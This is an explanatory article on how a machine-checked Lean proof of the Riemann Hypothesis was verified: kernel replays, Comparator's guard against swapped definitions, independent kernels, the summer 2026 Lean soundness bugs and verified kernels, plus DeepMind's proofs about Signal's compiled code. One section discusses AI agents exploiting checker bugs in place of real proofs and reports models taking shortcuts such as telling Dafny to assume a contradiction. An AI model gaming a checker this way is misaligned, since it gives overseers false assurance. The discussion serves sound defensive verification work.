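For Alpöge's main theorem and four related ones, the list contained only Lean's three standard axioms. The first, `propext`, treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets Lean treat equivalent things as the same object, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as one fraction. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that isn't empty. Most of modern mathematics uses equivalent principles, so these are not unusual assumptions.

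The list of axioms a proof depends on can change without anything being wrong. Artificial Wasteland found that a one-line theorem depended on two axioms in one release of Lean and three in the next, although nobody had changed the file. The new release proved a routine fact differently. All three axioms were standard, so the change was harmless.

### Running the kernel again

Lean's kernel normally checks each theorem during compilation. But users can write programs that extend Lean, and such a program can add a theorem without a kernel check. The Lean Language Reference mentions an option, `debug.skipKernelTC`, that turns the check off.

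The remedy is to replay the proof by sending every definition and theorem in the compiled files through the kernel again. Sutherland replayed all 175,187 files, and the kernel had accepted them all by about 18:17 UTC. The replay was particularly useful here because, according to Maier, some of the code skips the checks Lean usually makes before a theorem reaches the kernel. Skipping them is legitimate, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard.

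### Comparator and the fixed statement

A proof can pass all of these checks without being about the Riemann Hypothesis. For example:

```
namespace Main
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := True
theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := trivial
end Main
```

The theorem has the right name and its statement looks exactly like Alpöge's, but inside this namespace `RiemannHypothesis` means the trivial statement `True`, not Mathlib's definition. The theorem still compiles and needs no axioms, and any kernel will accept it. Anyone would see the problem in a four-line file, but the definition could be anywhere in 17 million lines.

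Comparator prevents such substitutions by comparing two files. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user writes a challenge file that states each theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The solution file must contain theorems with the same names and statements. The user also lists the theorems to compare and the axioms that a solution may use. Comparator then checks that the statements match, including the definitions they depend on, and sends the solution to one or more kernels.

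A challenge file for the Riemann Hypothesis can be very short. The American Institute of Mathematics states the hypothesis in one line of its file of open problems, using Mathlib's definition and a `sorry`. Someone checking a solution needs to read only the challenge file and the definitions behind it.

Lean users saw the need for such a tool before anyone had a proof this important to check. In a discussion on Zulip (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), one participant recalled that when somebody proposed a blockchain system for verified Lean proofs, the community immediately thought of many ways to cheat it. Another hoped that Comparator would get plenty of testing before anyone depended on it.

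Sutherland's challenge file contained all five of Alpöge's theorems and imported only Mathlib. Another group had published its own challenge export, and the two were identical. A separate program, con-leche, compared the challenge with the solution and confirmed all five theorems on the first day. Comparator's statement and axiom checks had also passed in one run, but its kernels were still running.

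### Checking with other kernels

Lean's kernel could have a bug that lets it accept a false proof. In July, a false proof had got past both Lean's kernel and an outdated copy of another kernel because each had its own bug (de Moura, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, 2026). A proof is therefore worth checking with several up-to-date kernels, preferably written by different programmers.

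These kernels don't need the original source code. Sutherland exported the proof as a 61.6-billion-byte list of definitions, theorems and proof steps. The export is inert, so nothing in it can run as a program and interfere with the checker. By 22:05 UTC on 20 November, he had these results:

| Kernel | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own, in the replay | the 175,187 compiled files | accepted all |
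| nanoda, written in Rust | the full export | accepted, in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | the full export | accepted, in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | the 175,187 compiled files | accepted all, five of them after he raised a limit on the number of steps |
| Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels | the full export | still running |

The last two runs took so long because those kernels use only one thread. If nanoda kept all 80 threads busy, its run amounted to about 37 hours of single-threaded work.

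Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, stopped without a verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. By 22 November, con-ron had accepted the proof too. Both programs come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* responds to the worry that one computer is just checking another's work by arguing that the two programs are very different. Claude works statistically and makes mistakes, while Lean's kernel applies fixed rules literally. Programmers have also written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

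### Robin's inequality

For readers who don't want to rely on the definition of the zeta function, there was one more test. Let σ(n) be the sum of all the divisors of n. Robin's inequality is the claim that for every whole number n greater than 5,040,

σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln ln n,

where γ is a constant, about 0.577, and ln is the natural logarithm. The inequality fails for 5,040 itself, whose divisors add up to 19,344, while the right-hand side is only about 19,237. For 10,080 it holds, with 39,312 on the left and about 39,878 on the right.

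Mathematicians already knew that Robin's inequality is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. Maier reports that the checkers combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formalization and obtained a Lean proof of the inequality.

This is good evidence that the original statement is not too weak. If Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis` were weaker than the real hypothesis, it shouldn't have been possible to derive Robin's inequality from it, because the inequality is as strong as the real hypothesis. To check the new statement, a reader needs to understand only divisors, logarithms and one constant. The combined proof had passed a full Comparator run by 22 November, while the run on the five original theorems was still unfinished.

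This test does not protect against a flaw in the kernels. If a bug let someone prove a false statement, it would let them prove anything, including Robin's inequality.

### From the announcement to a shorter proof

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks from Alpöge's archive and finished on 21 November, the day after the announcement. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all the files compiled, that the five theorems used only the three standard axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepted every file in a replay. In his run, nanoda checked the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) that the five theorems depend on, and found no errors.

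The Lean and Mathlib communities also published a joint statement that day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" that the proof is correct. The Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean both endorsed the statement, which certifies the Riemann Hypothesis itself. Alpöge's other four theorems extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes end in 3. Sutherland's and Rubinstein's checks cover those too, but not the wider families of functions that mathematicians often include in the "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis".

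The communities didn't wait for every run to finish. On the morning of 22 November, Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels were still checking the export, and the kernels in the Comparator run on the main proof were still running too. Buzzard had said he was waiting for Comparator. By then, Lean's kernel had accepted every file separately and four other kernels had accepted the proof, so an error would have had to get past all of them. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" was approximately zero.

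Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so one of the company's AI products helped to test another's work. This would be a serious weakness if readers had to take the reports on trust, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the tests, because Sutherland published the exported proof and his logs, and Rubinstein published his scripts. According to Xataka, dozens of people compiled the proof and got the same file.

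On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted two much shorter Lean versions of Alpöge's proof of the same five theorems, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. At 500 lines a day, reading the original would take about 93 years, and reading the compact version would take about five months.

Rubinstein's check of the compact edition finished on 26 November. All 794 files compiled, and after five hours Comparator reported that the five theorems matched the challenge file and that six kernels had accepted the proofs: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron, and Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels. Rubinstein ran Comparator without its sandbox, which his university's computers don't allow, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox. The runs left unfinished on 22 November therefore matter much less now, because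 the two Lean kernels that hadn't finished then have since accepted another proof of the same statements.

### Explaining the proof in prose

None of these checks explains why the Riemann Hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has started writing a guide to explain this, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The second draft, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and covers only the zeta function. It is meant to read like classical number theory, with statements that a specialist can follow.

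The guide derives the Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates. The inequality puts an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and the estimates concern Dirichlet characters, the functions used to define Dirichlet L-functions. The guide proves the estimates from theorems in the literature. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses and proves none of them outright, so the prose explanation has gaps even though the Lean proof is complete.

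The Lean proof also can't guarantee that the prose around those gaps is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish between an AI finding any Lean proof of the same theorem and translating the written argument step by step. In the first case, the AI may replace a faulty step with a correct one without reporting the change, and the kernel will accept the result while the paper remains wrong. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, mentioned earlier, is one of their examples.

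They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That theorem is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent specialists from checking one particular guide, though they will have to check it as they would any other paper. An error in Rubinstein's 265 pages would be no reason to doubt the Lean proof, and wouldn't be found by checking that proof.

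### Is a proof worth much if nobody can explain it?

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but noted that no human understands it yet. Few of the mathematicians who have commented seem to disagree with either point, but they differ on how much it matters that no one understands the proof.

A week before Alpöge's announcement, Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, argued in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that a person who relies on Lean doesn't really know that a theorem is true. He believes results that people have verified in Lean, but he considers that belief basically an appeal to authority. By his standard, he will know that OpenAI's results are true only once he has studied them and convinced himself.

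This standard is demanding, and a mathematician who cites a published theorem without studying its proof doesn't meet it either. Unlike a referee's report, a Lean proof at least lets the reader repeat the check. Sutherland gives the commands to do this with con-leche, which needs about 50 GB of memory and took less than four minutes on his machine. The reader still has to trust the checker and the axioms, but not Alpöge, Claude or Sutherland.

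In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), Thomas Hales writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilization. He and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. Twelve referees studied it for four years and, according to Xataka, ended up "99% sure" that it was correct. Hales then organised the formal proof, which he finished in 2014. For very long arguments, careful human reading may therefore be less convincing than a kernel's check.

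Others accept that the theorem is true but regret the lack of an explanation. In Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that reading a paper normally gives a mathematician a deep understanding of why something is true. He expects the proof to convince him, because the computer checks proofs much more strictly than he does, but he still has to work to understand it. James Maynard of Oxford was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem, but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Collas (2026), writing before the announcement, suggests that working towards a shared understanding is the one thing that cannot be mass-produced, and worries about who will pay for it.

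How much the missing explanation matters depends on how one wants to use the theorem. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann Hypothesis. Those proved to follow from it, such as Robin's inequality, are now theorems, and nobody needs to understand Alpöge's argument to use them. (Results that assume the hypothesis for functions beyond the Dirichlet L-functions still depend on an unproved assumption.) According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann proof differs because mathematicians had known for decades that Fermat's theorem was true, but they didn't know whether the Riemann Hypothesis was.

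But anyone hoping to use the same ideas on other problems needs the explanation. Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. One step in that method has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, and Claude helped Alpöge find a substitute. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, compares a correct and understood proof to "something like a Rosetta Stone", because it would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. A list of kernel verdicts can't complete that dictionary. The shorter Lean proof may help because specialists have much less to work through, and Alpöge has said he intends to write the argument up properly.

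The question also affects a $1 million prize, because the Riemann Hypothesis is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems. The rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hadn't decided whether to give Alpöge the prize.

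The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement of a formally verified proof a moment of enormous historic significance. The institute does not question the verification, but says reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It stands by the principles behind its rules, which it says concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

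## Errors in proof checkers and how they are contained

Several kernels accepted the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but this is good evidence only if the kernels are sound. A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. A single mistake in a checker can let it accept a proof of any statement, because anything follows from a contradiction.

Unsoundness is hard to notice because a kernel that accepts a false proof reports success as usual instead of crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, in which software breaks its own implicit rules, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

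### From the logic down to the hardware

The rules of a logic may themselves lead to a contradiction. In 1972, Jean-Yves Girard showed that an early theory by Per Martin-Löf, whose later work influenced Lean's logic, had this flaw. A proof checker that applied those rules would have been unsound even if its code had no bugs. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), earlier work had proved Lean's logic consistent, assuming that a certain extension of ordinary set theory is consistent. But in the abstract for the Isaac Newton Institute talk *Lean Meta-theory*, Mario Carneiro wrote that neither Lean's users nor type theorists understood the theory behind Lean well.

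Even if the logic is sound, the kernel's code may omit a check. There may also be bugs in the compiler that translates the code or in the runtime, which manages memory and does arithmetic on large numbers. For example, if the arithmetic library multiplies two numbers incorrectly, a correct kernel could accept a false equation.

Lean's runtime has had errors. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes describes one that let a program write outside the memory set aside for it, in every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another, in a function that cuts up text. Because of that error, Lean marked a very short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct, although the kernel was not at fault.

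Hardware can also fail. A flipped bit in memory could in principle make a checker accept a proof it should reject, but the same error is very unlikely to recur on another machine. Other code running in the same process may also interfere with the kernel.

### The Lean bugs of summer 2026

According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel throughout its release history. But in July 2026, people found several in Lean 4 within a few weeks.

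Lean's release notes (2026) credit Patrick Hulin with finding one of these bugs with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A new version fixed it on 22 July. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. Comparator was not affected.

The next error was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. According to de Moura, Lean's chief architect, the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

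Lean's kernel lacked a check in its code for nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways to build its elements, and it is nested if some of those elements are built from another inductive type that contains elements of the first, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The error was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic.

The lean4lean kernel had the same bug because its code for these types was ported from the official kernel. Nanoda made the missing check, but the copy that accepted Kumar's proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug. The developers had already fixed that bug, so a current copy should have rejected the proof. Comparator offered no protection by itself. The Lean project advised anyone who has to guard against malicious proofs to upgrade both nanoda and Lean.

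Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The AI found further programming mistakes. Nanoda caught all of them, and the developers fixed them. The developers also tightened the kernel's treatment of nested types, added tests based on the false proof, and made the online version of Comparator run an up-to-date nanoda by default. De Moura published postmortems on 1 and 24 August.

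The first postmortem names no established theorem that depended on these bugs. Ordinary proofs were unlikely to depend on them by accident, because only code that bypasses Lean's usual front end could trigger them. Some of the Riemann proof's code skips checks that come before the kernel, but that proof appeared in November, after the bugs were fixed.

### An AI that looks for a bug instead of a proof

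AI systems are getting better at finding such bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test of AI models on 21 old bugs in other software. Some models recalled some of the bugs from their training data, so the nine that no model recognised are the most informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found none of these nine, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

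When Claude Mythos 5 reviewed code, it found 11 of the 21 bugs without being told which rule the software should obey, and 20 when it was told. An attacker of a proof checker always has such a rule, because the checker must never accept a contradiction.

An AI that has to prove a difficult theorem could try to exploit a bug in the checker instead of proving it. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, calls this concern theoretical in *Riemann con leche* (2026). He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. He had only seen publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky.

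His observation is reassuring, but he could only report the cases he knew of, and a successful exploit looks like a valid proof until another checker rejects it. Models have also taken cruder shortcuts, such as telling Dafny to assume a contradiction. It makes sense to prepare for checker exploits before anyone detects one.

### What a second kernel adds

Suppose two kernels each accept one false proof in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both accept a given false proof with probability 0.001², or one in a million.

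Now suppose that they share a flaw. Let s be the probability that the shared flaw lets a false proof through every kernel, and q the probability that a kernel's own flaws let it through otherwise. The probability that all n kernels accept it is

s + (1 − s)qⁿ.

With s = 0.0002 and q = 0.0008, each kernel still accepts about one false proof in a thousand:

| Number of kernels | False proofs accepted by all, per million: independent flaws | With the shared flaw |
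|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 201 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 200 |

The shared flaw accounts for only a fifth of each kernel's errors, but it makes both kernels fail together about 200 times as often. A third kernel with the same flaw adds almost no protection. Because lean4lean copied the official code for nested types, nanoda offers more protection than lean4lean against a mistake in that code.

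The real probabilities are unknown, and they would not apply to an author who searches for a flawed proof that both kernels accept. Kumar's proof was accepted by two kernels with unrelated bugs. Having more kernels and repairing them quickly helps against such an author, because usable bugs then rarely exist in all of them at once.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that collects and tests kernels, had 36 checkers when Breitner wrote in December. If two of them disagree, at least one has a bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that exports a project and checks it with the official kernel and four others. The command also runs a hardened build of the official kernel, which is meant to stop when it detects memory corruption instead of silently giving a wrong answer.

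This rechecking takes a lot of computing. De Moura says the current approach doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. His team is working on a more compact export format and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

### How much belongs in a kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's design makes such bugs more likely because too much is built into the kernel. Lean's kernel has its own rules for inductive types, whereas Isabelle/HOL constructs these types from a few basic principles. The construction takes more work, but a mistake in it can't make the kernel accept a contradiction.

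Paulson also doubts the value of storing proofs for other programs to check. Robin Milner's design, introduced half a century ago, lets a program create a theorem only by calling the kernel's rules, so nobody has to store the proof. Stored proofs take up a lot of memory, and Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

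Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the mistakes found with OpenAI's AI. Those mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from a proof that anybody relied on, so Paulson's historical point may still stand, but they are evidence that a second kernel can catch real bugs. Stored proofs also let Sutherland check the Riemann proof with programs that share no code with Lean's kernel.

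Paulson's point about size is harder to dismiss, and Lean's developers have begun to simplify the logic a kernel must implement. Paulson recommends that anyone whose main concern is soundness use HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a formally verified version of HOL Light.

### con-leche, a kernel with a consistency proof

A verified kernel comes with a proof that its code can't accept a contradiction. Carneiro had been working towards one with lean4lean for years but hadn't finished by July. Breitner looked for a faster route.

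His first attempt was a checker that justified each of its steps in set theory. Whenever it simplified a Lean expression, it also had to prove that the result had the same set-theoretic meaning as the original. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made it too slow. The work also produced a more useful tool, which constructs all of Lean's inductive types, including nested ones, from five basic types.

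Con-leche avoids the work of justifying every step, because its proof covers the checking algorithm once and for all. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. The kernel is written in Lean, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof.

The theorem says that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each type becomes a set, and each expression of that type becomes an element of the set. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, so if con-leche accepts e as a proof of a statement P, then

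[e] ∈ [P].

For a false statement P, such as 0 = 1, the set [P] is empty. Any proof of P that con-leche accepted would have to be an element of [P], so con-leche can't accept one. This rules out a missing check like the one in July. It also answers doubts about the consistency of Lean's logic, for the part of that logic that con-leche accepts.

The result assumes that the set theory used in the model is consistent, and it doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a running program. Although it is verified, con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib, and it finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

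### con-ron, the same algorithm in Rust

To guard against errors in Lean's compiler and runtime, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. The result, con-ron, comes with a proof that it refines con-leche's algorithm, so the algorithm accepts any proof that con-ron accepts. The consistency theorem therefore applies to both.

The refinement proof uses Aeneas to translate Rust code into Lean, where people can prove facts about it. If that translation has an error, the proof could be about a slightly different program from the one that runs.

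The Rust compiler can also contain bugs, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's researchers found a previously undisclosed one. Most compiler bugs affect only certain programs, and nothing indicates that this one affects con-ron. De Moura argues that the same bug is unlikely to exist in both Lean's and Rust's compilers and runtimes. Running both kernels therefore protects well against compiler and runtime bugs, but not against a mistake in the consistency proof, on which both kernels depend.

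### Gödel's theorem and the charge of circularity

Claude wrote con-leche, and Lean's kernel checked the proof about it. Mathematicians now use con-leche to check Claude's other Lean proofs, which can look like a system checking its own work.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what such a proof can achieve. It says that a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Let L be Lean's logic, T the set theory that con-leche's proof relies on, and Con(X) the statement that X is consistent. If con-leche accepts everything that L can prove, its proof amounts to

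Con(T) ⇒ Con(L).

If L could also prove Con(T), it would prove Con(L), and by Gödel's theorem L would be inconsistent. So if Lean's logic is consistent, no proof in Lean can remove the assumption about set theory. An unconditional proof would show that the logic is inconsistent, and an inconsistent logic proves every statement, including its own consistency.

The assumption is fairly modest. Con-leche's proof follows the model in Carneiro's earlier result, which uses the standard axioms of set theory plus n "inaccessible cardinals" for each whole number n. These are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms, if consistent, can't prove they exist. Set theorists have studied much stronger assumptions for decades without finding a contradiction.

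One practical worry, which Gödel's theorem doesn't address, is that Lean's kernel wrongly accepted the proof about con-leche. This would lead to a false theorem only if con-leche had an error, Lean's kernel accepted its proof despite that error, and the false theorem's proof relied on that error. This is unlikely to happen by accident. A dishonest author could try to arrange it, but a sceptic can recheck con-leche's proof with nanoda, an independent checker written by Chris Bailey.

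### Certificates for solvers

The solvers that Dafny and Verus rely on are much larger than Lean's kernel, and solvers have soundness bugs too. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced check in cvc5 that could have invalidated proofs about zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it.

Other solver bugs only make proofs fail, which wastes the proof author's time but doesn't endanger the user. Cebeci et al. (2025) studied 11 queries on which Z3 was unstable, meaning that small, irrelevant changes affected whether it succeeded. Bugs in Z3 explained six of them.

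Certificates like those that Keel checks for Linux remove the need to trust the solver. Suppose a solver claims that no numbers x and y satisfy all of these:

x + 2y ≤ 4, x ≥ 2, y ≥ 2.

The certificate can be the multipliers 1, 1 and 2. Adding the second inequality to twice the third gives x + 2y ≥ 6, which contradicts the first.

Alethe and LFSC are two formats for such certificates. Alethe has a fixed list of rules, including one that records multipliers like these. LFSC keeps its rules in a separate file that a small general-purpose checker reads. This makes it easy to add rules for a new kind of reasoning, but the file becomes part of the trusted base.

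Dafny and Verus normally accept Z3's answer without a proof certificate. Producing one slows the solver down, and some of the solver's shortcuts may have no matching rule in the certificate's proof format. A certificate also covers only the formula that the solver received, so it can be valid even if Dafny or Boogie translated the program into the wrong formula.

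## Proving real software correct, down to the machine code

Even if Dafny translates a program into the right formula, a proof about the source code doesn't cover mistakes the compiler makes when it turns Rust or C into the instructions a processor runs. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* explains that the guarantee for verified source code also doesn't extend to hardware-specific instructions that may replace parts of that code for speed.

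In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced proofs about the compiled code of the encryption library that the messaging app Signal uses. A two-line function can show what changes when a proof moves from source code to machine code.

### One function at two levels

Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verify parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, as Rust source code. One of their examples, slightly simplified, finds the remainder when x is divided by 3,329, a prime number used in the encryption standard ML-KEM:

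```
fn reduce(x: u64) -> u64 {
    let q = (x * 1290168) >> 32;
    x - q * 3329
}
```

The constant 1,290,168 is 2³²/3,329 rounded up, and `>> 32` divides by 2³² and drops the fraction, so q is x/3,329 rounded down. For x = 5,000, q is 1 and the result is 1,671.

Aeneas, the tool also used for con-ron, translates this code into Lean. In the translation, every step either gives a value or fails, for example because a result is below zero. The theorem is that if x is less than 6,658 (twice 3,329), the function doesn't fail and returns the right remainder. The danger is that rounding the constant up makes q too large. Since 3,329 × 1,290,168 = 2³² + 1,976, the value of q before the fraction is dropped is

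(x/3,329) · (1 + 1,976/2³²).

For x below 6,658, this exceeds x/3,329 by less than a millionth. But x/3,329 is always at least 1/3,329 below the next whole number, so the excess is too small to raise q to that number.

Without some limit on x, the theorem would be false. The first number that breaks the function is 2,173,836, for which q is 653 instead of 652. Since 653 × 3,329 is one more than x, the subtraction gives −1, and the function fails in the Lean translation.

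On an Arm processor, nothing fails. With x in register x0 and the two constants in x8 and x10, the function takes three instructions:

```
mul  x9, x0, x8
lsr  x9, x9, #32
msub x0, x9, x10, x0
```

The last instruction multiplies x9 by x10 and subtracts the product from x0. The result is −1, which a 64-bit register can't store as an unsigned number, so it wraps around to 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 and the program continues with that value.

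A proof about these instructions therefore needs a formal model of the processor. In a toy version, the processor's state consists of its registers, its memory and the address of the next instruction, and each instruction turns one state into another:

```
structure Cpu where
  reg : Fin 31 → BitVec 64
  mem : BitVec 64 → BitVec 8
  pc  : BitVec 64

def lsr (s : Cpu) (d n : Fin 31) (k : ℕ) : Cpu :=
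  { s with
    reg := fun r => if r = d then s.reg n >>> k else s.reg r,
    pc  := s.pc + 4 }
```

Here `lsr` shifts the contents of register n right by k bits, puts the result in register d, and moves to the next instruction, four bytes later. It changes nothing else. A realistic model has to define every instruction the program uses in this way. Reservoir lists a Lean port of the cryptographic library s2n-bignum that puts its definitions of 64-bit words and memory in a part shared between processors and has a separate part for Arm.

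These definitions are part of the trusted base. If `lsr` were defined to shift in the wrong direction, Lean's kernel would still accept valid proofs, but they would be about a processor that behaves differently from the real one.

### What Signal's encryption should guarantee

Signal encrypts every message with a new key. In simplified form, each key comes from the one before:

kₙ₊₁ = H(kₙ),

where H is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. An attacker who steals k₅ can compute k₆ but not k₄, so earlier messages stay secret. This property is called forward secrecy.

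The formula alone would leave all later messages exposed. *The Double Ratchet Algorithm* (Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt, 2025) describes how the two phones prevent this by repeatedly exchanging fresh public values and mixing the results into their keys, so an attacker can't calculate later keys from earlier ones. This eventually shuts out someone who copied the keys once and then lost access to the phone, a property called post-compromise security. Signal's newer Triple Ratchet adds a component meant to withstand quantum computers. PQXDH, the handshake that starts a conversation, lets two phones agree on a first secret even if one of them is offline.

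### From an Arm model to 6.5 million lines of proof

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a system of AI agents to verify these protections in libsignal, Signal's implementation of the protocol. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the stages. The team first set the scope and wrote instructions for the agents. The agents then defined AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set that the binary uses, along with registers, memory, system calls and the behaviour of Linux processes. Next, people and agents wrote the specifications for libsignal's cryptography.

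The proofs have two parts. Just over 1.2 million lines of Lean deal with the mathematics of the protocol, and 5.3 million with the instructions in the binary. Chaudhuri and colleagues put the total at about 6.5 million lines, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor definitions. That is 250 lines of proof for every line that somebody has to get right. (The web description of the announcement by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, mentions only "over three million lines".)

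In outline, such an argument first shows that every run of the binary does only what the protocol's specification allows, and then that anything that follows the specification is secure. Combining these steps takes some care when the property is secrecy. For example, if a specification allows a program to output any number, a program that outputs the secret key still follows the specification.

The results cover the PQXDH handshake and the Triple Ratchet, and establish forward secrecy, post-compromise security, authentication and handshake secrecy. Chaudhuri and colleagues give both symbolic and computational proofs. A symbolic proof assumes perfect encryption, so an attacker can intercept and alter messages but can't read one without its key. A computational proof covers any attacker with limited computing power and shows that breaking the protocol would require solving a problem cryptographers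 believe is too hard.

Human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). The agents also audited the finished work and flagged about 1% of the codebase for human review. If "codebase" means all the Lean code, that is about 65,000 lines, more than twice the 26,000 trusted lines. It would be risky for people to review only what the agents flag, but an ordinary program can list the definitions behind a theorem without relying on the agents.

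According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, Swarat Chaudhuri told Wired that he doesn't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, because it would be taking exams it had set itself. The researchers write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove," and most of his team's effort went into specifications.

The verification took four weeks. If all nine authors worked on it full time, that comes to about 0.7 person-years, not counting the earlier work of building the system. Xataka notes that the Signal Foundation's own formal verification had given DeepMind a head start. DeepMind charged Signal nothing and hasn't disclosed what the computing cost.

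The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* reports that the analysis found no new vulnerabilities. That could mean that the code is good or that the specifications are weak. To help tell which, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases the agents produced a Lean proof that the altered version was insecure. This is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the agents had given up, and it shows that the specifications exclude those two bugs. However, the test covered only two bugs, and the researchers already knew about both.

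### Outside the theorem

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the binary was a harness, a small program built around the libsignal library for one-to-one sessions and messages, rather than the Signal app itself. The proof doesn't cover group chats, the app's screens or the rest of libsignal. If someone added code to the app that copied messages before encryption, the theorem about the harness would still be true.

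The proof also assumes that some of the cryptography is correct. Libnanews' *Signal* says that contracts and assumptions stand in for the low-level components. If the code for one of these components breaks its contract, the conclusion no longer follows. The SymCrypt proofs cover such components, including the hash function SHA-3 and ML-KEM, but in Microsoft's code, not Signal's.

Some limits come from the protocol itself. PQXDH protects secrecy against quantum computers, but its mutual authentication still relies on a classical assumption that such a computer could break. New keys also give little protection if an attacker keeps access to the phone.

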